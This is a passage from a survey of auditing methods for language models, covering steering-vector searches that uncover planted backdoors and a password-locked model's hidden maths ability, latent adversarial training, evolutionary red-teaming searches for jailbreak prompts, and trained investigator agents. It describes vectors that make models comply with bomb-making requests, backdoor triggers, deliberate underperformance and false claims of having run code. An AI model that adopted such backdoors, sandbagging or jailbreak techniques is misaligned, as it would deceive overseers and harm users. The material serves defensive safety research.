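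Mack and Turner then trained 100 orthogonal vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply. The search found both backdoors without a trigger, an example or a description. However, Mack and Turner had tuned the settings by hand and knew what they had planted, and an auditor without that knowledge wouldn't know when to stop tuning.

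The method missed a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added, and wrote that 4+2 equals 8. Mack and Turner found no setting that produced this behaviour, probably because the score rewards large changes and this backdoor alters only a few digits of an otherwise normal answer. They consider this backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as vulnerabilities inserted into code.

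The method also brought out the model's ability to reason step by step. Mack and Turner gave the base model a prompt with one solved example, which gave the answer without showing any working. The model copied this style and got only 11% of new problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors they trained on this prompt made it reason step by step, and one of them raised its accuracy to 63%. Mack and Turner had not designed the search to look for reasoning, and the vector was too simple to have taught the model arithmetic.

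In a third test, they trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model comply, and two others made it answer as if the question were about Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft.

An auditor can apply the same vector to other prompts to see whether its effect is general. The Minecraft vector's effect did generalise, since the model also explained how to tame a cat in the game. But the vector also made the model say that players tame wolves with fish, whereas the unsteered model correctly answered that they use bones. A mistake that appears under steering may therefore be a side effect of the vector rather than a mistake the unsteered model would make.

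### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO measures only the size of the change at the later layer. Its successor, deep causal transcoding, also models the direction. Let Δ(R·v) be the average change at the later layer when a vector v of length one, scaled up to length R, enters at the earlier layer. The method approximates this function by a sum of simple parts:

Δ(R·v) ≈ Σₖ cₖ · (exp(aₖ·v) − 1) · bₖ

Each part has an input direction aₖ, an output direction bₖ and a weight cₖ. The more v points along aₖ, the further the later layer's activations move along bₖ. For example, aₖ might stand for "this request is harmful" and bₖ for "refuse". The input directions serve as steering vectors.

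The training algorithm learns all the directions together. In each round, it makes the input directions orthogonal, computes the gradients of each aₖ's effect along its bₖ, and replaces every direction with its gradient, rescaled to length one. The final directions don't have to be orthogonal. About ten rounds are usually enough, while MELBO could need 100 to 1,000 steps. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single GPU.

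The method also has a procedure for choosing R, the vector's length. When a vector is very short, the change it causes later in the model is proportional to its length. The procedure lengthens random vectors until the actual change differs from this proportional prediction by a set amount, on the theory that the model's meaningful computations begin to respond at about that point. This worked on several models, but on a Mistral model trained to answer harmful requests with gibberish, the calibrated length was too short to do anything useful until the experimenter multiplied it by four.

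One experiment measured how much of a hidden ability the method could recover from a password-locked model. The model, a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, correctly answered 65% of questions from a mathematics benchmark when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model and scored 3%. The experimenter learned 512 vectors from eight questions and picked the one that did best on 32 more. On 100 new questions, this vector raised accuracy to 23%, recovering (23 − 3)/(65 − 3), or 32%, of the hidden performance.

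That result shows that the model was withholding something, but 23% was far from its true ability. The search was also not fully unsupervised, because picking the best vector required the correct answers. These are easy to get for mathematics, but would be harder to get for an ability whose results the auditor can't check.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. They used gradient descent to look for more vectors, orthogonal to the first and to each other, that produced nearly the same activations at a later layer. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to each other. More than 800 of the vectors they found made the model write code.

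It isn't clear what these vectors are. The model may represent a common concept such as code in many redundant ways, or the search may have found artificial directions that have no role in the model's normal operation. One reason to favour the second explanation is that the new vectors had to be much longer than the original, which had length 7. When Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of them to that length, the effect disappeared. The average of the first 20 didn't produce code either. On the other hand, the vectors worked on a range of prompts, and the same search found far fewer close copies of a vector that made the model talk like an alien. If any sufficiently long vector could imitate any other, the two searches should have gone about equally well.

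The number of vectors is a poor guide to the number of behaviours. If a search returned 1,000 orthogonal vectors and 800 of them made the model write code, it would have found at most 201 behaviours. To estimate coverage, an auditor has to group the vectors by the behaviour they produce. Requiring orthogonality can also waste compute, since the search may find hundreds of vectors that produce the same common behaviour before it finds one that produces a rare behaviour.

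Deep causal transcoding found similar redundancy in refusal. On Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, 240 of 512 vectors passed a threshold for making the model comply with harmful requests, scored by the difference between the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry". Adding the average of these vectors scored 9.8, compared with 7.9 for a typical single vector and 14.2 for the best one, so the vectors were probably not noisy copies of a single direction.

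Deleting directions from the model gave the opposite result, with the average direction working better than any single one. This may be because the model normally relies on one main direction to recognize harmful requests, while many others can override refusal when added. A safety measure that addresses only the main direction would leave the others available.

Some behaviours may have no steering vector. In a later unsupervised search on Qwen1.5-14B, the experimenter trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices. Unlike a fixed vector, an adapter can change the activations differently depending on the input. The training rewarded outputs that differed from the original model's. It also rewarded confident predictions, because without this second term the model produced gibberish. The experimenter repeated this 20 times and each time calculated the average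 difference in activations between the adapted model and the original.

Five of the 20 runs gave interpretable vectors that reproduced much of what the adapters did. These included vectors for asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. Another run made the model brash and rude in almost every context, but adding its vector to the original model didn't have that effect, so a search over single vectors might never have found the rudeness.

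### Training against latent perturbations

Developers can use the same kind of search to train a model. In latent adversarial training, an inner search looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model behave as badly as possible. An outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

minimize over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ; x, δ), with the length of δ at most ε

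The loss L is high when the model behaves badly. Searching over activations is attractive for finding backdoors because the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Whatever its wording, the trigger has to change the model's activations somewhere, and adding δ to the activations may reproduce that change on a prompt without the trigger.

Casper and colleagues (2024) used the technique to remove backdoors without knowing the triggers or having examples of the bad behaviour. It usually did better than adversarial training on inputs across image classification, text classification and text generation. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) introduced a targeted version, in which the inner search looks for activation changes that make a particular kind of harmful output likely. This version improved on existing methods for removing backdoors, again without knowledge of the trigger.

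Mack and Turner object that most defences against backdoors assume the developer knows the bad behaviour, if not the trigger. This objection applies to the targeted version but less to the original, whose inner search is only for ways to make good behaviour less likely. Neither version shows the developer what the backdoor did. MELBO is roughly the inner search without the outer step that trains away what it finds, and a person reads the results instead.

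Two recent methods deal with unknown triggers without an inner search. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in three model families that training a model to ignore one trigger can also suppress backdoors that the training never targeted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a similar idea deliberately. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which also weakens the unknown backdoor because the two cause similar changes in the activations. The defence depends on this similarity, which the defender can't check without first finding the unknown backdoor.

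### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built the vectors from contrasting examples, added them at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 grade how strongly each reply showed the intended trait, from 0 to 100. The averages for four of their five categories were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
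|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. If so, steering is better for finding concealed dispositions than for finding hidden knowledge.

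The steered replies were much less relevant to the question than the prompted ones, averaging 44.0 compared with about 80, and much less coherent, averaging 49.3 compared with about 88. Steering also raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but this increase is hard to interpret because a model that gives irrelevant, incoherent replies will make things up anyway.

The ranking of categories also depends on the strength, α. As Bas and Novak increased α, the trait score first rose, then fell as the replies broke down. Scores for personas and style peaked highest, while those for personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and fell sooner. The experiment covered only one model and one layer, so the order in the table may not hold elsewhere.

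Steering can also move the answer in the wrong direction on some prompts, even when it works on average. Braun counted how often this happened for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. The earlier differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with their average, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. For (1, 3) and (1, −3), the similarity is only 0.32, so their average represents both poorly. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single straight direction.

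Researchers disagree on whether such measurements can predict success. Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked, with a correlation of −0.045. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. They used a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups:

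SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

A large distance is less useful if the examples are widely scattered, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tests also differed, since Bhattarai and Alhanai measured shifts in the logits of multiple-choice answers, whereas Bas and Novak graded free text, which is closer to what an auditor reads. The ratio cannot be applied to MELBO's vectors, because an untargeted search has no positive and negative examples to compare.

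Other recent results vary just as much. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the answer, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports scores of 0.98 to 1.00 out of 1 for steering the model Tülu-3-8B on tests of excessive refusal. If a vector for a suspected disposition has no effect, the model may not have the disposition, or steering may work badly for that disposition.

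Steering can also have effects unrelated to the intended behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that even a vector for shorter answers made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more vulnerable to jailbreaks. So if a model complies with a harmful request under a disloyalty vector, for example, the auditor should try some unrelated vectors before concluding that the compliance is connected to disloyalty.

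## Searching by mutation and selection

Most of the searches described so far need gradients, which outside testers seldom get. Evolutionary search needs only the text of the model's replies. It keeps a population of prompts, alters them, and retains the ones that score best. (EPO also keeps a population, but it uses gradients to choose the alterations.)

### One generation

A run starts from a set of ordinary prompts, often taken from a public list of harmful questions. Each generation then has five steps:

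1. Send every new prompt to the target model and collect the reply.
2. Pass the reply to a judge, such as another language model or a moderation service. The judge's score is the prompt's fitness.
3. Select parents, favouring prompts with high fitness.
4. Write new prompts from them. Mutation alters one parent, for instance by rephrasing it, and crossover combines parts of two.
5. Discard the weakest prompts, so that the population stays the same size.

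Random changes to the text would mostly produce nonsense, so current systems use a language model to rewrite the prompts. This keeps them readable without a fluency penalty. Any kind of judge can be used, because the algorithm doesn't require the gradient of the judge's score.

The weakness of the plain version is that one kind of prompt takes over. Suppose a population has eight prompts of different kinds, one scoring 0.5 and the rest 0.4. In each generation, every prompt has one child of the same kind with the same score, and the algorithm keeps the best eight of the sixteen. The leading kind has two members after one generation, four after two, and all eight after three. A difference of 0.1 has eliminated the other seven kinds, any of which might have led to better prompts later. Shelar and Desell (2026) report in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*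 that existing evolutionary methods often collapse in this way onto a small family of prompts.

### One winner per cell

Quality-diversity search prevents the takeover by making each prompt compete only with similar prompts. In the best-known version, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), the designer chooses a few features of a prompt as the axes of a grid, called the archive. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far with its combination of features. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to evolve training questions, gives the rule that a new prompt x′ takes a cell if the cell is empty or if f(x′) > f(y), where y is the current occupant.

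Suppose an auditor is looking for prompts that make a model claim to have run code when it hasn't. The axes are the tone of the request and the type of task, and the fitness is the fraction of replies that contain the false claim:

| | Arithmetic | Data analysis | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.2 | 0.6 | empty |
| Formal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The algorithm picks the casual data-analysis prompt and mutates it by rewriting it in formal language. The new prompt scores 0.4, so it replaces the prompt in the formal data-analysis cell, which scored only 0.1. The casual prompt stays in its own cell.

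If the mutation had produced a formal arithmetic prompt with the same score, the algorithm would have discarded it, because the prompt already in that cell scores 0.5. It would have kept a casual debugging prompt with any score, even zero, because that cell is empty. So a filled cell doesn't always contain a prompt that works.

The search may also keep a prompt in a cell because one reply happened to score well, and then reject better prompts. An auditor can guard against this by sampling several replies to each prompt, but that uses up the budget faster.

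### Rainbow Teaming

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, the 2024 method that applied MAP-Elites to red teaming language models (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). For safety testing, the archive's axes are the category of harm and the style of attack. The algorithm picks a prompt from the archive and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. Another language model then compares the attacked model's reply to the new prompt with its reply to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the worse reply gets the cell. The method compares replies because picking the worse of two is easier than giving each a consistent score.

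Samvelyan calls the prompts in the archive stepping stones, because a prompt that works in one cell can be a good starting point for another. Rainbow Teaming also searched for questions that models answer wrongly and for cybersecurity failures. Its prompts served as training data to make models more robust. Meta used the method to test and improve the safety of Llama 3.

### Species instead of cells

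A grid can only hold the kinds of prompt that its designer thought of. ToxSearch-S, Shelar and Desell's method, has no grid and forms groups, called species, as it runs. The most toxic prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25, and otherwise waits in a reserve pool where it may later found a species of its own. The distance between prompts u and v is

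d(u, v) = 0.7 · d_text(u, v) + 0.3 · d_reply(u, v)

where d_text compares the embeddings of the two prompts and d_reply compares how a moderation service rated the two replies. Each species can hold at most 25 prompts, and one that stops improving no longer supplies parents.

Shelar and Desell ran each version five times for 50 generations, with Llama 3.1 8B both writing the prompts and answering them. In these first results, the search with species reached a peak toxicity of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 without species. Only the highest scores differed, since the 95th percentile was about 0.30 in both versions.

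Shelar and Desell (2026) did not see the higher peak again in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a larger comparison. They ran each method seven times, with about 1,000 evaluations per run. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak, below both RainbowPlus, a descendant of Rainbow Teaming, and the version without species, although the differences were not statistically significant. The earlier experiment matched the number of generations but not the number of evaluations, so the version with species may have reached a higher peak because it tested more prompts.

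The ranking of the methods by prompt diversity depended on the measure. RainbowPlus had the greatest average distance between its 50 most toxic prompts, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters.

The same paper spread the search over several processors. A central process kept track of the species, while workers wrote and tested prompts. With four workers, the median run took 4.0 hours instead of 12.8, and peak toxicity did not change detectably. But the four-worker runs ended with significantly more species, apparently because prompts reached the central process in a different order. If the number of species depends on the number of processors, it is a poor measure of how many kinds of failure the model has.

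It depends even more on how the algorithm decides that two prompts are similar. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), one measure of similarity was the distance between embeddings, and the other was whether a language model judged that each prompt implied the other. The experiment combined each measure with two ways of forming species. One compares every prompt with a leader. The other links prompts in chains, so that A and C end up together if both are close to B, even when they are far from each other. Each combination had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations, with the goal of producing replies that a moderation service rated as illicit:

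| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

The search with two species tied for the best score, but its settings grouped prompts poorly. When the researchers applied the same settings to an earlier collection of 3,139 prompts, 81% of the grouped prompts were off topic for their species, compared with 2% for embeddings with chains. The scores varied too much between runs to show that chains scored higher than leaders. In all five versions, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on, the tendency that species were meant to counter.

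The two top-scoring searches differed in what they found. With embeddings, the 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With implication, most of the prompts that scored above 0.9 belonged to no species, and 34 of these 70 descended from a single starting prompt. But the topic labels came from the 50 starting prompts, so they measure how much of the original variety survived, not how many new kinds of failure the search found.

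### Grids of strategy, encoding and harm

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves a short description of an attack and generates the prompt from it. The description names one of six strategies, such as role-play or a hypothetical framing, and one of six ways of encoding the text. The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and prompt length, which is divided into six ranges.

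The search filled 36 of the cells, or 17%. This percentage is not very informative, because a prompt's length partly depends on its strategy and encoding, and many of the other cells may be impossible to fill. There are also only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so the about 900 queries in a typical run would be enough to test each pair 25 times without any evolution.

The best attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.8 out of 1, mostly by combining a framing with an encoding. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every strategy peaked at 0.4, the score for an ambiguous reply. Mitra doesn't conclude from this that the model would withstand a larger search. Selection can't work when all the candidates are tied. A hidden behaviour that depends on an exact phrase would cause the same problem, since every prompt without the phrase would score zero.

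*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) later compared four generations of Google's Gemma models. The search ran three times on each model, using a grid of six strategies, six encodings and eight harm categories. An attack succeeded if a small Llama model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded, first for 400 unaltered requests from a standard benchmark and then for the prompts in the evolved archives. The last column counts every archive prompt that the model did not refuse.

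| Model | Unaltered requests | Evolved archive | Evolved, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, so safety did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Mitra acknowledges that three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. Attacks rarely worked across generations. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts produced harmful replies.

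The success rates depended heavily on how success was defined. The first version of the paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and reported a 100% success rate for copyright violations in all four generations. When a reply had to be harmful to count, the rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

### What a full archive leaves out

Archive coverage is the fraction of cells that a search has filled. Because the designer chooses the cells, high coverage doesn't mean that the search has covered most of the model's behaviours. For example, none of the axes in Mitra's grids would separate a model that is secretly loyal to a country from one that isn't, so a search could fill every cell without touching on the subject.

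Several filled cells can also reflect one weakness. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, applied MAP-Elites to models that score each step of a piece of reasoning. The search edited correct solutions so that the final answer became wrong but the average score went up. Successful edits filled 10 of the 25 cells, but in a control experiment all 47 successes came from padding the solution with extra steps, which raises the average if the new steps score well. Very different prompts can also fall into the same cell, where the archive keeps only the best one. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, the archive kept growing after about 100 evaluations while the diversity of its contents barely changed.

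Judges also make mistakes. The judge in Mitra's first study looked for refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 replies put its error rate at about 12%. In the Gemma study, a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that the smaller judge had labelled harmful. Selection makes these errors worse, because a prompt that wrongly gets a high score keeps its cell.

Results can also vary greatly between runs. The success rate for copyright on Gemma 4 was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third. These percentages suggest that all 36 cells for that category were full, in which case two runs found one successful attack each and the other found 25. An auditor who stopped after the first run would have seen almost no sign of the problem, despite having a full set of cells.

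Shihab and Afrin also prove that the fraction of cells covered doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining failure can be. If a developer repairs the failures in every cell but one, and that cell contains the worst failure, the worst case hasn't improved. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 82% of them left a failure 95% as severe as the original worst, and repairing 96% left one 62% as severe.

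A guarantee about the worst case needs to say how far any possible attack is from one that somebody has checked:

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

Here ε is the highest severity among the checked attacks, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one, and L limits how quickly severity can change with distance. Nobody knows L or r for prompts. Changing one word can switch on a backdoor, so L may be very large.

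Archives can still be useful despite these limits. Shihab and Afrin value the archive as a record that others can audit. It shows which kinds of attack the search tried, which succeeded, and which still work after a repair, and they recommend reporting these figures separately. Mitra argues that a map of strategies and encodings is more informative for a safety team than a single success rate, because it shows which combinations need attention. An archive also gives some protection against collapse. With the same budget, a search for the single strongest attack on the step-scoring models succeeded in 3 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites. These are good reasons to keep an archive, but they support claims about the cells, not about the model as a whole.

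### Evolution and repeated sampling

A tester can fill an archive without evolution by asking a language model for thousands of independent prompts, sorting them into the same grid and keeping the best in each cell. Evolution is worth using only if it does better than this with the same budget.

The Gemma table can't settle the question because each evolutionary run tried up to 10,000 prompts and kept the best, while the baseline sent 400 requests once each. None of the ToxSearch-S experiments included independent sampling either.

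In Shihab and Afrin's comparison, random edits and systematic enumeration both did better than evolution. With 45 evaluations per problem, each succeeded in 12 of the 25 cells, while MAP-Elites succeeded in 10. Training on the random attacks also repaired the model at least as well as training on the MAP-Elites archive. But a grid of 25 cells is small enough to enumerate, so evolution had little opportunity to help. *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (2025) found that genetic search did better than ordinary ways of sampling from a model already trained to write attacks. It attributes the advantage to building new prompts from promising earlier ones.

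Further evidence, from work in which language models evolve computer programs, is mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested independent sampling and a simple method that shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully. In every setting, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these baselines did not consistently surpass two leading evolutionary systems, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and did worse on the three problems it examined.

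Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks while varying the number of separate starts and the length of each run. On one task, the strategy that did worst with a single start did best with forty. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) adds that some strategies use more text per candidate, so equal numbers of candidates don't mean equal budgets. It also reports that a fivefold improvement on one task disappeared when the winning programs were re-run, along with the ranking of methods that depended on it.

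The case for evolving prompts rather than sampling them repeatedly is still weak. Evolution should help most where partial success is common and easy to score, because a slightly better prompt is then a useful starting point for further mutations. Searching for toxic outputs fits this description better than searching for a backdoor with an exact trigger.

### Evolving activations

Evolution can also work on vectors, although no published search for hidden behaviours seems to have evolved activation edits, either alone or together with prompts. The nearest precedents had other aims. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (2022) evolved soft prompts to improve a model's performance on ordinary language tasks. It used an algorithm called CMA-ES, which draws each generation of vectors z from a bell-shaped distribution:

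z ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

The algorithm scores the vectors, moves the centre m towards the better ones, and adjusts the step size σ and the shape C to make directions that worked more likely. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor that inserts evolved vectors at every intermediate layer, which is close to evolving steering vectors. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) used CMA-ES to change how a robot-control model behaves, but it evolved small additions to the weights rather than to the activations.

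An auditor with white-box access might still want to evolve a steering vector, because a judge's verdict on a finished reply has no usable gradient. Evolution could maximize the judge's score directly, whereas MELBO maximizes the change in later activations. The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. For a model with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, C has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate, and each score requires the model to write a full reply. *Black-Box Tuning* relied on evidence that a few hundred dimensions are enough for many language tasks, but nobody has shown that they are enough for finding hidden behaviours.

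## Training a model to write the prompts

Greedy coordinate gradient and evolutionary search start from scratch for every new target behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained an investigator, a language model that reads a specification of the behaviour and writes prompts to elicit it. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but afterwards it only has to generate a batch of text for each new behaviour.

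### Sampling from the posterior

In the simplest case, the target behaviour is an exact reply y. The investigator learns the whole distribution of prompts that could have led to y, instead of looking for the one prompt that makes y most likely. By Bayes' rule, this distribution (the posterior) is

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

*BayesPrompt* samples from the same distribution, p(x | y), but must rerun its sampler for each answer. The likelihood, p(y | x), favours prompts that are likely to produce the answer, and the prior, p(x), favours natural text. The denominator, p(y), is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

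The prior can outweigh a large difference in likelihood. Suppose a string of gibberish makes a model claim to have run code with probability 0.9, while an ordinary request for data analysis does so with probability 0.01. If the gibberish has a prior of 10⁻⁶⁰ and the request has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, the request's posterior probability is about 10³⁸ times higher. Auditors usually prefer this ordering because they want to know what a user was probably asking when the model gave that reply. But the prior is a language model's estimate, so it may differ from how often users actually type each prompt.

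Li and colleagues trained the investigator to maximize

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · H + β₂ · E[log p(x)]

where H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, a measure of their variety. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator samples exactly from the posterior. Otherwise it samples in proportion to p(y | x)^(1/β₁) · p(x)^(β₂/β₁). In one experiment, Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, which gives the likelihood ten times the weight of the prior. The prompts stayed fairly fluent partly because the investigator had started out as an ordinary language model.

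### Three stages of training

The first stage of training relies on the fact that it is easier to get a reply from a prompt than to find a prompt for a given reply. Li and colleagues had the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, continue a million passages of web text. They then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they often fail to produce the desired reply.

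The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), favours prompts that work. The investigator writes several prompts for each y, and the target model's likelihood determines which prompt in a pair is the winner, x⁺, and which is the loser, x⁻. Training then maximizes

log σ(β · log[p_θ(x⁺ | y) / p_ref(x⁺ | y)] − β · log[p_θ(x⁻ | y) / p_ref(x⁻ | y)])

Here p_θ is the investigator, p_ref is a copy of the investigator from before the update, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, and β limits how far the investigator moves away from the copy.

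The investigator tends to settle on a single strategy, often asking the model to repeat the target text. Such a prompt produces the text, but it only shows the auditor that the model can repeat things. Too many rounds of DPO can also turn the prompts into gibberish.

The third stage uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that optimizes a difficult objective by solving a series of simpler approximations and averaging the solutions. Each round trains a new investigator by DPO, with the reward

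r(x) = log p(y | x) − λ · log p_prev(x | y)

where p_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. The second term rewards prompts that the earlier investigators would rarely write.

Suppose a request for repetition has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a natural lead-in has a log-likelihood of −1.0. If the first investigator writes the request with probability 0.9 and the lead-in with probability 0.01, then with λ = 0.5 their rewards in the second round are −0.05 and 1.30, so the second investigator learns to write the lead-in. The final investigator is a mixture of the investigators from all the rounds.

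One target text was an encyclopedia entry on the red panda. After DPO, the investigator copied most of the entry into the prompt. In the next round it wrote a fact sheet about the animal, and in the round after that it invented a news story about red panda research.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 target texts. DPO alone raised the average log-likelihood from −1.23 to −0.92 but cut the entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. The mixture of four rounds had an entropy of 1.43. Its prompts were less effective than DPO's on average, with a log-likelihood of −1.15, but its best prompt for each text was better, at −0.53 compared with −0.62. The mixture is therefore the better choice for an auditor who can try several prompts per behaviour.

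When the auditor describes the behaviour in a rubric instead of giving an exact reply, Li and colleagues split the task between two models. One writes a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and the other writes a prompt to elicit that reply. A single model they trained to write prompts directly from rubrics did no better than the reverse model.

### Success rates

The table gives success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, counting the best of 25 prompts for each target:

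| Task | Targets | Reverse model | After DPO | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Signs of mental disorders | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Li and colleagues' headline figure for harmful requests after DPO is 100%. They compare the first two rows with published results for greedy coordinate gradient, which were 57% for strings and 56% for requests. They acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable, because the published ones were for Llama 2 and used different test examples. But the investigator's prompts were readable and no longer than 128 tokens.

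On exact strings, DPO produced nearly all the success, and the example prompts just tell the model to repeat the string. On misconceptions, the reverse model did almost as well as the full method. Li and colleagues compared only the stages of their own method on that task, so it isn't clear how many of the misconceptions Llama would have repeated if simply asked about them.

Some of the successes are also open to interpretation. For the belief that red makes bulls angry, the investigator asked an ordinary question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the model gave the misleading answer that the cape's colour helps to provoke the bull. For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, though, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten, and the model described how vampire saliva alters DNA. The judge counted that as a hallucination, but the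 model may just have been role-playing.

### A bound on rare behaviour

When the target is an exact string, every prompt gets a usable reward, because the model assigns the string some probability, however small. A judge that grades finished replies gives much less information. Suppose one prompt makes a model falsely claim to have run code in 1 of 10,000 replies, and another does so in 1 of 1,000. The second is ten times better, but if a tester samples one reply to each, both will almost certainly score zero. With 64 prompts of the first kind in each training step, more than 99% of steps would contain no success, and those steps would give reinforcement learning no basis for favouring one prompt over another.

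Transluce's 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) to deal with this. Schwettmann of Transluce explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the method gets a smoother reward by sampling replies from a separate proposal model. The proposal model readily shows the behaviour, and could be, for example, the target model with an extra instruction to claim that it ran the code.

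Let A be the set of replies that show the behaviour, p(y | x) the target model's probability of reply y, and q(y | x) the proposal model's. If the proposal model produces only replies in A, then

P(A | x) ≥ E[p(y | x) / q(y | x)], with y drawn from q

because the average weights each ratio by q(y | x), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of p(y | x) over the replies that q can produce. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

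log P(A | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)], with y drawn from q

The right-hand side is the simplest form of the PRBO. The tester estimates it by sampling a reply from the proposal model and computing the probability that the target model assigns to that reply, so the target never has to misbehave by itself. If the bound is tight, the two prompts in the example score about −9.2 and −6.9, so the investigator can learn to prefer the second long before either prompt reliably elicits the behaviour.

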